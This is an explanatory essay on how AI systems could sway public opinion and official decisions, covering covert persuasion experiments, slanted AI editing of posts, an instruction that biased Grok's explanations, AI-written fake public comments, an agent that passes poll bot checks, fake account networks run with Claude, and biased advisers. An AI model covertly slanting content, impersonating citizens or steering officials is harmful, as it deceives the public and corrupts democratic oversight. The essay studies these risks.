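Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign gets 5% of the public to have one overt conversation, while 60% use an assistant that argues by stealth. On the yes-or-no question, Kalla's effects were 21 percentage points for overt persuasion and 1 point for stealth. The campaign would therefore move the average by 0.05 × 21 = 1.05 points, and the assistant would move it by 0.60 × 1 = 0.6 points.

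Now suppose that a rival campaign has equally effective conversations with another 3% of the public, and that another 20% use an assistant with the opposite slant. If opposing effects cancel, the overt campaign has the same net effect as if it had reached only 2% of the public unopposed, and the first assistant as if it had reached 40%. Finally, suppose that all persuasion stops a month before the vote and that a third of each effect remains, as Rand reported for American voters.

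| | Overt conversation | Stealth assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on each person reached | 21 points | 1 point |
| Share reached (assumed) | 5% | 60% |
| Average change across the public | 1.05 points | 0.60 points |
| Share reached by the other side (assumed) | 3% | 20% |
| Change after opposition | 0.42 points | 0.40 points |
| Change a month later, with a third remaining | 0.14 points | 0.13 points |

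The two methods end up almost equal, although one is about twenty times as powerful per person. But people do not stop using an assistant a month before a vote. If continued use replaced whatever effect faded, the assistant's figure would still be 0.40 on the day of the vote, nearly three times the overt campaign's. Nobody has measured whether continued use does this. The overt campaign could also hold its conversations in the final week, if people were willing to have them then.

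Several of these inputs are probably too high. A reach of 5% is about three times the response rate Tadepalli reports, and at 1.7% the overt campaign would start from 0.36 points instead of 1.05. People who reply to a campaign's text may already agree with it, whereas Kalla's participants heard the case against their own view. A slanted assistant also talks to people who already agree. If they are half of its users, it can win over only the other half, and its first average falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The stealth effect may also be zero.

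Changes this small could decide a close vote. Suppose a million people vote in a referendum on the heater fees, and 0.4% of them switch from no to yes. Those 4,000 people change the margin by 8,000 votes, because each switch removes a no and adds a yes, so a referendum that would have failed by 5,000 votes passes.

Few votes are that close, and a campaign doesn't know in advance which ones will be. Suppose the forecast is an even split, with a standard deviation of 4 points in the final share. The chance that the result falls less than 0.4 points below the threshold is about 4%, so a persuader with this advantage would expect to change two outcomes in fifty such contests. That could matter a lot to a party fighting for control of a legislature, but it is far less than the power to choose who wins. The effect would also be almost impossible to detect afterwards, because ordinary polling errors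 are several times larger.

### Tools that change what people write

An AI system can also influence opinion when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. People increasingly ask models to improve a post before publishing it or to explain one they have read. If the model has a slant, its edits and explanations may change the message readers get.

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) measured such changes. The researchers, from the Hasso Plattner Institute and the Oxford Internet Institute, gave nine models sentences and posts that people had written on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control, atheism and nuclear energy. They told the models to turn an argument into a post or improve an existing post, while preserving the original voice and meaning.

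Tsirtsis and colleagues then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), using five classifiers per topic that compared the text with human-written examples from both sides. The bias of an edit is the new score minus the old one. If a post on feminism scores 0.70 before editing and 0.76 after, the bias is 0.06 towards feminism. In the main analysis, they kept only edits that stayed on the same side as the original, since users would probably notice and reject a version that contradicted them.

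The models still shifted the posts in consistent directions. Gemma 3, one of Google's open models, introduced a measurable bias on every topic in the main analysis, in favour of the topic in every case except atheism. Models from different companies leaned in broadly similar directions, perhaps because they were trained on much of the same internet text. Switching tools is therefore a weaker defence than it would be if each company's model had its own slant, and the models' slants may not cancel out as the opposing slants did in the table above.

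Asking a model for its opinion is an unreliable way to find the slant it adds to people's posts. The correlation between stated view and added slant was 0.41. On atheism, for example, the models stated a positive view but tended to push posts the other way.

Some of the measured bias could come from the classifiers, which may mistake a more polished style for a stronger opinion. To check this, Tsirtsis and colleagues told the models to adopt various ideologies, and the scores moved as expected. For example, the bias in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed as the instructions became more conservative. This is good evidence that the scores track opinion, though human readers might perceive a smaller difference than the classifiers do.

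Models can also distort a message when they read it. *Stance Drift* (2026) simulates both writing and reading by having a model argue for a given stance and then having the same model extract the stance from the text, over 112 propositions. On the proposition that people should abandon the use of AI, some of GPT-5.4's arguments called for strong rules and human oversight instead. These examples do not show how often stances drift.

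### Tools that change what people think

A writing assistant might affect its user as well as the user's readers. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant configured to argue for one side. The assistant affected the opinions in the posts, as judged by 500 other people, and shifted the writers' own answers in a later survey.

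A model may also move opinion without being told to take a side. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people had a spoken conversation with GPT-4o and gave their opinion on a scale from −5 ("not far enough") to 5 ("too far"). When the model was instructed to argue for "not far enough", it moved opinion 0.96 points in that direction compared with a control group. With no instruction to take a side, it still moved opinion 0.37 points in the same direction. This second estimate is considerably uncertain (a standard error of 0.14), but it is more than a third of the effect with instructions.

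These results seem inconsistent with Kalla's, since both experiments easily measured influence that people had not asked for. The most likely explanation is that Kalla's participants had less exposure to the persuasion. Jakesch and colleagues had everyone write about the subject on which the assistant was biased, then surveyed them immediately afterward. Kalla's chatbot could influence people only when its subject came up among everything else they use a chatbot for. Concealment may therefore weaken persuasion only slightly, and much less than a lack of opportunities does.

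### How small edits could add up

An edit of a few hundredths on a scale from 0 to 1 would hardly matter if it affected one reader once. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined what might happen when people read one another's edited posts, form opinions and post again. They adapted the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard mathematical model of social influence. In every round, each person's new opinion is a weighted average of the opinion they started with and the opinions they see from others:

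new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion seen.

The weight λ measures stubbornness. At λ = 1 people never change their opinions, and near 0 they just follow the others. The AI system alters the second term because people see the opinions it has edited.

In an invented example, everyone starts at 50 on a 100-point scale of opinion on the heater fees, with λ = 0.3. The assistant moves each post a tenth of the way towards 70, so a post at 50 reads as 52. After one round, everyone's opinion is 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 52 = 51.4. The assistant then edits their next posts from 51.4 to 53.3, which raises opinion to about 52.3. The rises become smaller each round, and opinion settles at 53.8, a total shift almost twice the size of the first 2-point edit.

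For a linear edit like this one, and a network in which everyone is equally stubborn and influence balances out, Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that the final shift equals the one-off bias multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)).

The strength of the edit is 1 − m, so m = 0.9 in the example and the multiplier is 0.7 ÷ 0.37, or 1.9. The network amplifies the bias only if m(1 − λ) is greater than λ. When people are stubborn, with λ = 0.6 for example, the final shift from the same edit is only 1.3 points, less than the original bias.

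The researchers also used the edits they had measured from Gemma 3 in simulations on real networks. The main network came from Twitter and had about 80,000 users and 1.7 million connections. When 60% of the simulated users always edited their posts with Gemma 3, average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was largest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the model favoured the minority view.

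The researchers used real networks and real edits but simulated the people, drawing their starting opinions and stubbornness from assumed distributions. The results depend heavily on the assumed stubbornness. In the linear formula, the multiplier cannot exceed (1 − λ)/λ, where λ is the weight people give their starting opinion, so a factor of 8.9 requires a weight of about a tenth or less. That seems low for abortion, on which many people have firm views, and more plausible for a technical rule that nobody had considered before. The simulated users also took each edited post at face value. Real readers might discount a post if they recognised an assistant's style, and they also hear from news media and from friends offline.

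### One instruction on X

A platform can change such a slant by rewriting the model's instructions. The "Explain this post" feature on X, formerly Twitter, uses the Grok model to add context to users' posts. Because X publishes the feature's instructions, Tsirtsis and colleagues could reproduce the feature and remove parts of the instructions one at a time.

The researchers asked Grok to explain each of 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts five times. Each explanation contained three claims, and GPT-5.4 classified all 1,170 claims as pro-life, pro-choice or neutral. For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most of the claims supported the post and 4% opposed it. After allowing for repeated claims about the same post, Grok's claims were 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (95% interval 9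 to 38). They were also 4 points more likely to oppose a pro-choice post than a pro-life one (1 to 8).

The instructions contained four guidelines on what makes a good explanation. One was to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is internet slang for unapologetically frank). Including it increased the gap in support by 20 points (11 to 28). Without it, neither bias was statistically significant. None of the other three guidelines had a similar effect on both biases.

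The guideline does not mention abortion, and the audit cannot show whether anyone at X intended this result. The pattern would fit Herman and Chomsky's theory, in which a slant can follow from an owner's general outlook without anyone ordering it. The difference between the two sides does not prove inaccuracy either, since some posts may have had more evidence behind them than others. The sample was small, and a model did the classifying. The audit shows that one sentence can change what a platform's users read about a contested subject, but no readers took part, so it does not measure what they go on to believe.

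### Why both results can be right

Kalla found almost no change after eight weeks of stealth persuasion, while Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated a large drift from edits that users might not notice. These results are compatible because they concern different outcomes. Kalla measured what participants thought, whereas an editing tool can change what a writer appears to think without changing the writer's own view. A resident who is mildly worried about heater fees may publish a post that sounds firmly opposed and remain mildly worried. Any effect on opinion then occurs among her readers, who believe they are hearing from a neighbour.

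Kalla's experiment would have missed this route because it compared individuals and did not follow the people they talked to. The simulation assumed that readers respond to what they see, and that assumption most needs evidence. Kalla's result is a reason to expect a modest response, because his participants hardly changed their views when a chatbot brought up arguments in passing. But people may trust a neighbour's post more than a chatbot's passing remark, and they see far more posts about a controversy than they have chatbot conversations about it.

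To find out, researchers would need to randomise whole communities instead of individuals. A platform's writing tool would have a measured slant in some communities and as little slant as possible in others. Researchers could also vary the share of users with access to the tool, for instance none, 30% or 60%. They would record how often the subject came up, compare posts before and after editing, and survey everyone's private opinions for several months. The most informative group would be people who never used the tool but had friends who did. If the simulation is broadly right, their opinions should drift too, and more so where more of their friends used it. If the posts changed but nobody's private opinion did, the tool would be distorting only the appearance of public opinion.

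*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) proposes related measurements for one-to-one conversations, including how far a deliberately biased model can push people from their initial stance compared with an unbiased one, and whether people notice the attempt. It also says that moving people with strong prior views may take many interactions, so experiments may have to run for a long time.

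Such an experiment would have to be very large. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, a simple comparison of individuals needs about 13,600 people in each group. Randomising communities instead of individuals roughly doubles that number if each community has 100 people whose opinions are slightly correlated (0.01). Few academic teams could recruit 27,000 people per group and follow them for months. A large platform could do it in an ordinary product test, and it already records most of the necessary data, except users' private opinions.

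## Can automated systems counterfeit public demand?

Regulators and legislators cannot see private opinions, so they infer what the public wants from letters, comments, polls and online discussion. Someone who can produce these signals on demand doesn't need to change public opinion to influence officials. In June 2025, the Los Angeles area's air board had more than 20,000 emails opposing rules on heater fees, and it would have had them even if residents' views on the fees were the same as a year earlier.

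### Why a flood of letters means something

A letter is informative partly because it takes effort to write, as Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, point out in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Someone who mildly dislikes a fee will rarely spend half an hour writing about it, so a hundred letters suggest that many people care a lot.

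An official can learn less about public opinion from a flood of letters when something else could have produced it. Suppose a board member thinks opposition to a rule is equally likely to be broad or narrow. She puts the chance of a flood of letters at 60% if opposition is broad and 10% if it is narrow. When a flood arrives, she should be 86% sure that opposition is broad (0.60 ÷ 0.70). Now suppose there is also a 50% chance that a hired campaign will produce a flood whatever the public thinks. The chance of a flood rises to 80% if opposition is broad and 55% if it is narrow, so a flood should leave her only 59% sure that opposition is broad (0.80 ÷ 1.35).

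An official who doesn't know about hired campaigns will be much too confident that a flood of letters reflects public demand. Once she knows about them, she will rightly give less weight to every flood of letters, including one from residents who wrote each word themselves. Counterfeit letters can therefore make it harder for real people to be heard even when nobody is fooled.

### The net neutrality comments

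In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites, or charging companies more for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General's office later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, Associated Press, 2021).

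A campaign for repeal, run on behalf of the broadband industry, produced about 8.5 million of the fake comments. An industry group, Broadband for America, reportedly spent $4.2 million on it, according to NYSSCPA's *NY AG James Says Broadband Industry Flooded FCC with Fake Comments* (2021). That is about 50 cents per comment. Marketing companies lured people to websites with free gifts, took their identities and made up the responses, the Attorney General said in a statement carried by WBFO (2021). Her office found no evidence that the internet providers knew of the fraud, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021). On the other side, a single college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million fake comments, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

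The fake comments probably did not decide the outcome, because the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, already favoured repeal. They were also easy to spot. Only 6% of the comments were unique, and seven texts made up 38% of submissions. Kreps and Kriner say that the government foiled the attempt only because the technology was so crude. This seems generous to the FCC. Detecting fake comments protects a decision only if officials then discount them, and according to Gizmodo's *After Net Neutrality Vote, Fake Comments Are Still Flooding Federal Websites*, the FCC made sure that its IT staff would not block fake comments, mostly because it feared accusations of censorship.

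### What language models change

Counting duplicates does not reveal a letter-writing campaign if every letter is worded differently. Human campaigners already try to avoid duplicates. *Handleiding publieke consultatie over single-use plastics* (2026), a Dutch guide to answering a European Commission consultation, supplies answers but tells supporters to put them in their own words because the Commission removes duplicates. A language model can reword the answers thousands of times, for well under a cent per letter, and can add a plausible job, family and neighbourhood to each letter.

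But the broadband campaign could already copy its text for free, and presumably spent most of its 50 cents per comment on finding names and addresses to attach to it. Language models don't make real names much cheaper to find. They can easily invent people, but an official can check whether a resident exists by looking her up or writing back to her.

Kreps and Kriner ran a field experiment in 2020 to test whether officials can tell when a letter is machine-generated. They had students write left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, wrote new ones based on these. The researchers then sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators. They counted the replies, assuming that a busy office would not answer an obviously machine-written message.

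Legislators replied to the students' letters only about 2 percentage points more often than to GPT-3's. On gun control and health care the reply rates were nearly identical, and on education GPT-3 did slightly better, though that difference could be due to chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes its letters did worse, by about 4 points. Some of GPT-3's letters contained mistakes that gave them away, such as one in which "Rebecca Johnson" introduced herself as a single father. A few legislators also said their districts were so small that they could spot a fake by the name.

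A reply is a weak measure of influence, since an office may send a polite answer to a letter it then ignores. The experiment shows that offices usually treated GPT-3's letters the same as students' letters, but it doesn't show that either changed a vote. It also tested a very early model, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with a newer one. A current model would make fewer mistakes like Rebecca Johnson's, which should narrow the gap between AI and student letters, but legislators now have more reason to be suspicious than they did in 2020, before ChatGPT.

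### Letters in other people's names

In the American cases from 2025 and 2026, the evidence of borrowed or false identities is much stronger than the evidence that AI wrote anything. Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, reports that several of the South Coast emails came from one CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people, and that one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had written.

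CiviClick says that it contacted more than half a million people to get its 20,000 messages, according to Government Technology. An honest campaign could plausibly achieve that response rate of about 4%. Three out of five people said they had sent nothing, but five people are too few to show how common such denials were. Even if they were a random sample, the true share of disowned letters could be anywhere from 15% to 95%. Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, said in a sponsored article that the platform "made the ultimate difference", but he had a reason to advertise his success. The board sent the rejected rules back to a committee, with no date for another vote.

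Further north, regulators in the San Francisco Bay Area were considering rules to phase out gas water heaters. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 of the letters opposing the rules. The Bay Area Council, a business group whose members include the oil company Chevron, had paid the software company for its services. Ten people named as senders told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had not sent any letters. The regulator's staff had taken note of the local opposition, and in spring 2026 they recommended a one-year delay. Nobody has shown that the letters caused the recommendation, or that Chevron's donation to the Council paid for them. Eighty-five letters would go unnoticed among 22 million, but they can look like widespread opposition at an agency that normally receives only a few.

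Officials can expose the fraud by replying to the letters. In North Carolina, Takemura writes, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, and the constituents named in them had no idea what the commissioners were talking about. CiviClick had worked on that campaign too.

An Ohio case suggests that exposing fake comments doesn't always change the decision. Kowalski's *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments* reports that the state's Power Siting Board refused a permit for a 94-megawatt solar farm. The developer had found at least 34 comments from people who apparently gave a false name or lied about living in the county, according to Kowalski's *Are Faked Public Comments About To Tank An Ohio Solar Farm?* (2026). The board acknowledged the suspicious comments but deferred to local governments, which opposed the project. So the fakes may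 have made no difference, unless they had also influenced the local governments. There is no evidence that AI wrote them.

### Two tobacco consultations

Britain's health department removed fraudulent responses from an October 2023 consultation before they could distort the result. It had asked for views on smoking and vaping rules, including limits on disposable vapes, and received 118,756 responses. It classified 90,835 of them as fraudulent, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses*. All but two of these gave the same answer, opposing the limits. Of the valid responses, 79.6% supported the limits. If the department had counted every response, and if every valid respondent answered that question, support would have appeared to be about 19%.

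The ban on disposable vapes went ahead in June 2025, so the fake responses did not change the decision. The responses came in rapid succession from a small group of internet addresses and repeated much of the same wording, which suggests an ordinary script more than a language model, although headlines attributed them to AI. Researchers from the universities of Edinburgh and Bath could not establish who was behind them.

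Language models helped write responses to a 2026 European Union consultation on tobacco rules, but real people sent them. Philip Morris put up posters with the slogan "Your Voice Your Choice" in tobacco shops. Customers who scanned a code on the poster answered multiple-choice questions, and an AI tool then wrote a first-person text they could send to the European Commission, according to DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules*. The consultation drew more than 80,000 responses, while 97% of such consultations get fewer than 1,000.

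The Dutch broadcaster NOS and the journalism platform Pointer ran about 65,000 of the responses through a program that detects AI-written text. It classified 35% of them as entirely AI-written, and 71% of the 786 from the Netherlands. *Philip Morris rejects press claims it ‘rigged’ the EU tobacco consultation* (Torbidoni, 2026) reports these figures, but DutchNews puts the overall share at about 30%. Detectors can make mistakes, and their results don't show whether the sender agreed with the text. Philip Morris replied that users had full control because they could edit the text and decide whether to send it.

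The tool's design is more damaging to the company than the use of AI. Users chose from eleven "important aspects" of the issue, only one of which supported stricter rules. In at least 50 texts, the tool also added arguments against stricter rules that the users had not picked. These details come from *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026), a summary of the journalists' investigation by the National Committee Against Smoking, a campaign group. A smoker who read the text and agreed with it was expressing a real opinion. The texts with added arguments are harder to defend, because the Commission would read those arguments as the views of people who had never chosen them.

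A large majority of responses would have opposed the rules even without the tool. Centrum.cz's *Komise posbírala desítky tisíc návrhů, jak regulovat nikotin. Co z nich vyplývá?* reports a count by a pro-innovation network of think-tanks, which found that more than 90% of responses raised at least one objection to the Commission's plans. If 35% of all responses were AI-written and all of those objected, about 85% of the rest still did. The people who wrote the rest were not a random sample of Europeans, and other companies may have mobilised some of them. In *Motie van het lid Synhaeve c.s*, a motion in the Dutch parliament, Synhaeve (2026) alleges that British American Tobacco used a similar tool.

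The Commission said that it would take AI campaigns into account when weighing the responses. It planned to propose new rules around the end of 2026, so the effect on the decision was still unknown when these reports appeared. According to DutchNews' *Philip Morris rebuked over AI campaign against EU tobacco rules*, the Dutch advertising watchdog reprimanded Philip Morris for breaking the ban on tobacco advertising, so the ruling would not stop a gas company, for example, from offering its customers the same kind of tool.

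### Fake people in opinion polls

An official who distrusts letters can turn to polls, in which pollsters choose whom to ask instead of waiting for people to write. But many pollsters now recruit people online and pay them a small sum to answer. In a November 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested whether an AI system could pose as one of these people. He built an agent that answered questionnaires in keeping with an assigned background. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch bots and careless respondents.

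Unlike the simulated respondents discussed earlier, which researchers used openly, Westwood's agent could enter a poll without the pollster's knowledge. He calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses, at about five cents each, would have changed which candidate led in seven national polls before the 2024 American election.

The numbers are so small because the polls were close. In a poll of 1,500 people, a 2-point lead is 30 people, so 31 fake respondents can reverse it for $1.55. But the fakes raise the trailing candidate's share by only about 1 point, which is less than the poll's margin of error, and a careful reader would have called the race a tie both before and after. Moving support for the heater fees from 50% to 55% would take 167 fakes, or a tenth of the enlarged sample. That would still be cheap for anyone who could get 167 false identities into the pollster's recruitment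 pool.

Westwood showed that an agent can do this, but did not show that anyone has used one to rig a published political poll. Someone who cheats to collect survey payments has a more obvious motive than a campaign does, and would add noise to the answers without favouring either side. Pollsters who draw names at random from a list of addresses or voters are also less exposed than those who accept volunteers.

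### Crowds of invented people

Online discussion is the least formal of these signals. Journalists and officials' staff read it to learn what people are angry about, but they rarely know who is posting. Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warn in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, published in *Science* in 2026, that one operator could run many AI-controlled accounts with lasting identities and memories. The accounts would pursue a common goal but say different things, and adjust to the reactions they received. Repetition exposed older bot networks, as it did the net neutrality comments.

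Schroeder and colleagues worry mainly about false consensus. People judge which views are normal partly by how many others seem to hold them, so a crowd of invented people could change real opinions as well as misrepresent them. The Music Lab researchers found something similar when they reversed the download counts and most of the falsely popular songs became truly popular. But people give up very little by trying a different song, and they may be slower to change their minds about abortion or a tax. In their *Science* article, Schroeder and colleagues argue that the danger is likely, but they do not measure its effect.

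Some companies seem to have built parts of such a system. In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese firm, about a system that uses AI to profile people and produce tailored propaganda. According to the documents, GoLaxy had worked on campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan and collected data on 117 members of the US Congress. The company denied running a bot network. Such documents can show what a firm wanted to do or sell, but not how many people saw the results. Nobody outside the company appears to have measured that.

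In April 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that a commercial service had used its model, Claude, to run more than 100 fake political accounts for clients in several countries. Claude wrote posts and decided when an account should comment on, like or share someone else's. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral. An interaction can be as slight as a like, so this figure is an upper limit on the number of people the service persuaded. But a hundred accounts might be enough to counterfeit public demand if they all complained to the same town council.

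### Who gains from cheaper letters?

Officials have dealt with mass mail for decades and already discount it. American agencies must respond to the significant points commenters raise, but rulemaking is not a vote, so ten thousand copies of an argument should count for no more than one. Surveys of congressional staff by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises Congress, have repeatedly found that individually written messages carry more weight than form letters.

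This is a good reason to doubt that counterfeit letters routinely decide policy, and it fits the net neutrality case. It is less reassuring about the future, because a language model can make a form letter look like an individual one, which staff take seriously. Elected officials may also care how many letters arrive, even though the law on rulemaking does not require it. South Coast insiders thought the emails had mattered, although regulators there could see that the volume was very unusual.

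Large numbers can also be genuine. The Critic points out that an EU consultation on daylight saving time received 4.6 million responses in 2018 without any conspiracy. Supporters of clean air use prepared campaigns too. Earthjustice's *Tell SoCal regulators* asked readers to send the South Coast district messages in favour of the heater rules. A prepared message is as acceptable from a gas company's customers as from an environmental group, provided the people named on the letters agreed to send them.

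AI writing help may also make the letters that officials receive more representative. Someone who writes poorly, or in a second language, may have a strong case about the cost of a new furnace but lack the confidence to write it down. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2025 that language models had helped write about 18% of the text in complaints to the US consumer finance regulator by late 2024. The share was slightly higher in areas where fewer people had degrees. A regulator that threw out every AI-written letter would exclude many people who need help with writing, as well as the fakes.

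Small organisations might benefit similarly from automated lobbying, in which a model finds the bills that affect a client and drafts letters to legislators. John Nay tested this in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (2023). OpenAI's GPT-3.5 correctly judged whether a bill was relevant to a company 75% of the time, but answering "irrelevant" every time would have been right 71% of the time. Current models would very probably do much better. A charity that cannot afford a lobbyist could then follow every bill that affects it, as large companies already do. It would still lack the money to contact half a million people from a database, and as text gets cheaper, that kind of access explains more of the difference between rich and poor campaigns.

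## How can an AI adviser steer an official decision?

Officials usually read a summary or recommendation before they decide, rather than thousands of letters or every evaluation of a programme. Whoever writes it can influence the decision without changing or faking public opinion. Long before language models existed, economists showed that, in theory, an adviser can steer even an official who reasons perfectly and knows exactly what the adviser wants.

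### An adviser who tells no lies

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate each case but must report the results honestly. The judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent, yet she convicts 60% of all defendants. The same arithmetic applies to a minister choosing among government programmes.

Suppose a minister is considering 100 job-training programmes, of which 30 would work and 70 would fail. She can't tell which are which, and she adopts a programme only if it is at least 50% likely to work. Without advice, she rejects all 100 and is right about the 70 that would fail.

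Now the minister gets an adviser that can identify which programmes would work and aims to get her to adopt as many as possible. It recommends all 30 that would work. It also recommends each failing programme with a probability of 3/7, which adds another 30. A recommended programme is therefore 50% likely to work, which is just enough for her to adopt it, so she adopts all 60. She is right about the 30 that work and the 40 she rejects, or 70 in total. Without advice, she would have adopted none and also been right about 70. With an honest adviser, she would have adopted only the 30 that work and been right about all 100.

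The adviser hasn't deceived her about the odds. She first believed that each programme had a 30% chance of working, and her beliefs after the advice must still average 30%. They do, because she now gives 60 of the 100 programmes a 50% chance and the other 40 no chance (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%). The adviser loses nothing by making her certain that those 40 will fail, since she would have rejected them anyway, and doing so raises her estimate for the other 60 to her threshold.

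In general, if a share p of programmes would work and the minister adopts a programme only when the probability that it will work is at least t, with p below t, the adviser can get her to adopt a share p/t. If she could commit to requiring 75%, the adviser could do no better than to recommend the 30 working programmes and 10 failing ones. She would then decide correctly on 90 of the 100. The adviser gains most when an official will act on a recommendation that is barely more likely than not to be right.

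### Does a trained model fit the theory?

The result depends on the minister knowing the adviser's rule. Kamenica (2019), reviewing the field, says it studies decision-makers who understand how the information they receive is generated. The adviser must also be unable to depart from the rule. Otherwise it would recommend all 100 programmes, and the minister would learn nothing from its recommendations and adopt no programmes.

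Kamenica and Gentzkow point to settings where this kind of commitment is realistic, such as drug trials, whose designs researchers must register before collecting data. A language model's behaviour is also partly fixed. Between updates it answers similar questions in similar ways, apart from some randomness, and anyone with access can test it on thousands of invented programmes, which nobody can do with a human adviser.

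An AI adviser may not follow the rule that testers measured, because the vendor can later update the model and the ministry's contractor can change its instructions. Bengio and colleagues also report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so even an unchanged model may advise the minister differently than it did in testing.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies a case in between, in which an official source sometimes follows its published method and sometimes says what a leader wants, and the audience cannot tell which. The paper's example is a central bank, but the same reasoning applies to the minister. Suppose her adviser is honest except that, in one case in five, a hidden setting replaces its answer with "adopt". It then recommends the 30 working programmes and 14 failing ones. The minister should still follow it, because 68% of those would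 work. If the setting applies in half of all cases, the adviser recommends 30 working programmes and 35 failing ones, and she should ignore it because fewer than half would work.

The weaker assumption is that the minister knows the adviser's rule. If she wrongly believes that the adviser is honest, it can recommend all 100 programmes and she will adopt them all. She will be right about only 30, far fewer than with no adviser. By Strudler's test, this adviser has manipulated her, whereas one whose rule she knew would have persuaded her. She would eventually notice how many programmes failed, but training programmes can take years to show results.

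### Why a known bias limits influence

A minister who knows what her adviser wants can protect herself even if the adviser has made no commitment. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that an adviser with a known bias can convey only a rough version of what it knows.

Suppose the best fee on a gas furnace could be anything from $0 to $100, all equally likely. The adviser knows the best fee, but its target is $10 higher. If it named an exact figure, it would add $10, the regulator would subtract $10, and the adviser would then have reason to add more, so the regulator can't believe any exact figure. But the adviser can credibly say whether the best fee is above or below $30. The regulator then charges the middle of that range, which is $65 if the answer is above and $15 if it is below. The adviser has no reason to misreport, because the true answer never leads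 to the fee farther from its target. When the best fee is exactly $30, the target is $40, which is $25 away from both fees. When the best fee is lower than $30, $15 is closer to the target, and when it is higher, $65 is closer.

The average fee is then 0.3 × $15 + 0.7 × $65 = $50, which is also the average of the best fees. The adviser's bias therefore makes the regulator's decisions less accurate but does not raise the average fee. Crawford and Sobel proved in general that an adviser can credibly tell a decision-maker more when their aims are closer. In this example, an adviser with a bias of $2 could distinguish up to five ranges, but one with a bias of $25 or more could say nothing the regulator would believe.

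If the regulator had thought the adviser was unbiased, the fee would have been about $10 too high nearly every time. Officials who use language models often face the same problem. They may suspect that a model is biased, but they can't correct for the bias because they don't know its direction or size.

### Choosing the order of the votes

An adviser can also steer a group without telling its members anything about the options. Suppose a three-member committee has to choose between a fee on gas heaters, a rebate for electric ones and no rule. Ana prefers the fee, then the rebate, then no rule. Ben prefers the rebate, then no rule, then the fee. Carla prefers no rule, then the fee, then the rebate.

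The fee beats the rebate by two votes to one, the rebate beats having no rule, and having no rule beats the fee. This is called a Condorcet cycle. If the committee votes on two options first and then puts the winner against the third, the order of the votes determines which option wins.

| Option held back for the final vote | Winner if members always vote for the option they prefer | Winner if members look ahead |
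|---|---|---|
| No rule | No rule | Rebate |
| Fee | Fee | No rule |
| Rebate | Rebate | Fee |

If committee members look ahead as they vote, that changes which option wins under a given order, but whoever sets the order can still get any of the three results. When "no rule" comes last, for example, Ana can see that the fee would lose to it, so she votes for the rebate in the first round.

Charles Plott and Michael Levine had a chance to try this in their flying club, which had to choose a fleet of aircraft from a few hundred possibilities by majority vote at a single meeting. They had their own preferences and could shape the agenda. They concluded in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) that, within a range of circumstances, controlling the agenda alone seems to be enough to control a group's decision.

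An adviser cannot change the result by reordering the votes if one option would beat each of the others head to head and members simply vote for what they prefer. An adviser also has to know the members' preferences. Language models have been poor at predicting individuals from a few facts about them, but board members often have long public voting records. An AI assistant that drafts a meeting paper could therefore affect the result by which options it lists and in what order, perhaps without anyone intending it. No experiment seems to have tested this with AI-written agendas.

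### Mayors with a biased assistant

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested how a biased adviser affects ordinary people, rather than the ideally rational official assumed in the theory. They recruited 299 Democrats and Republicans online and asked each to act as a mayor dividing a city's leftover funds among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Participants sent a first budget to a chatbot for feedback, discussed it and then submitted a final version. The chatbot was GPT-3.5 Turbo, with hidden instructions that made it liberal, conservative or neutral.

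The biased chatbots changed the budgets of people with opposing politics. Democrats who talked with the conservative chatbot took 5.7 percentage points of the budget from education and 2.7 from welfare, and gave 5.5 more to veterans and 3.0 more to public safety. Republicans who talked with the liberal chatbot moved about the same amount in the other direction, adding 5.0 points for education and 3.4 for welfare. In both groups, about 8.4% of the budget moved between these two pairs of services, or $840,000 of a $10 million budget.

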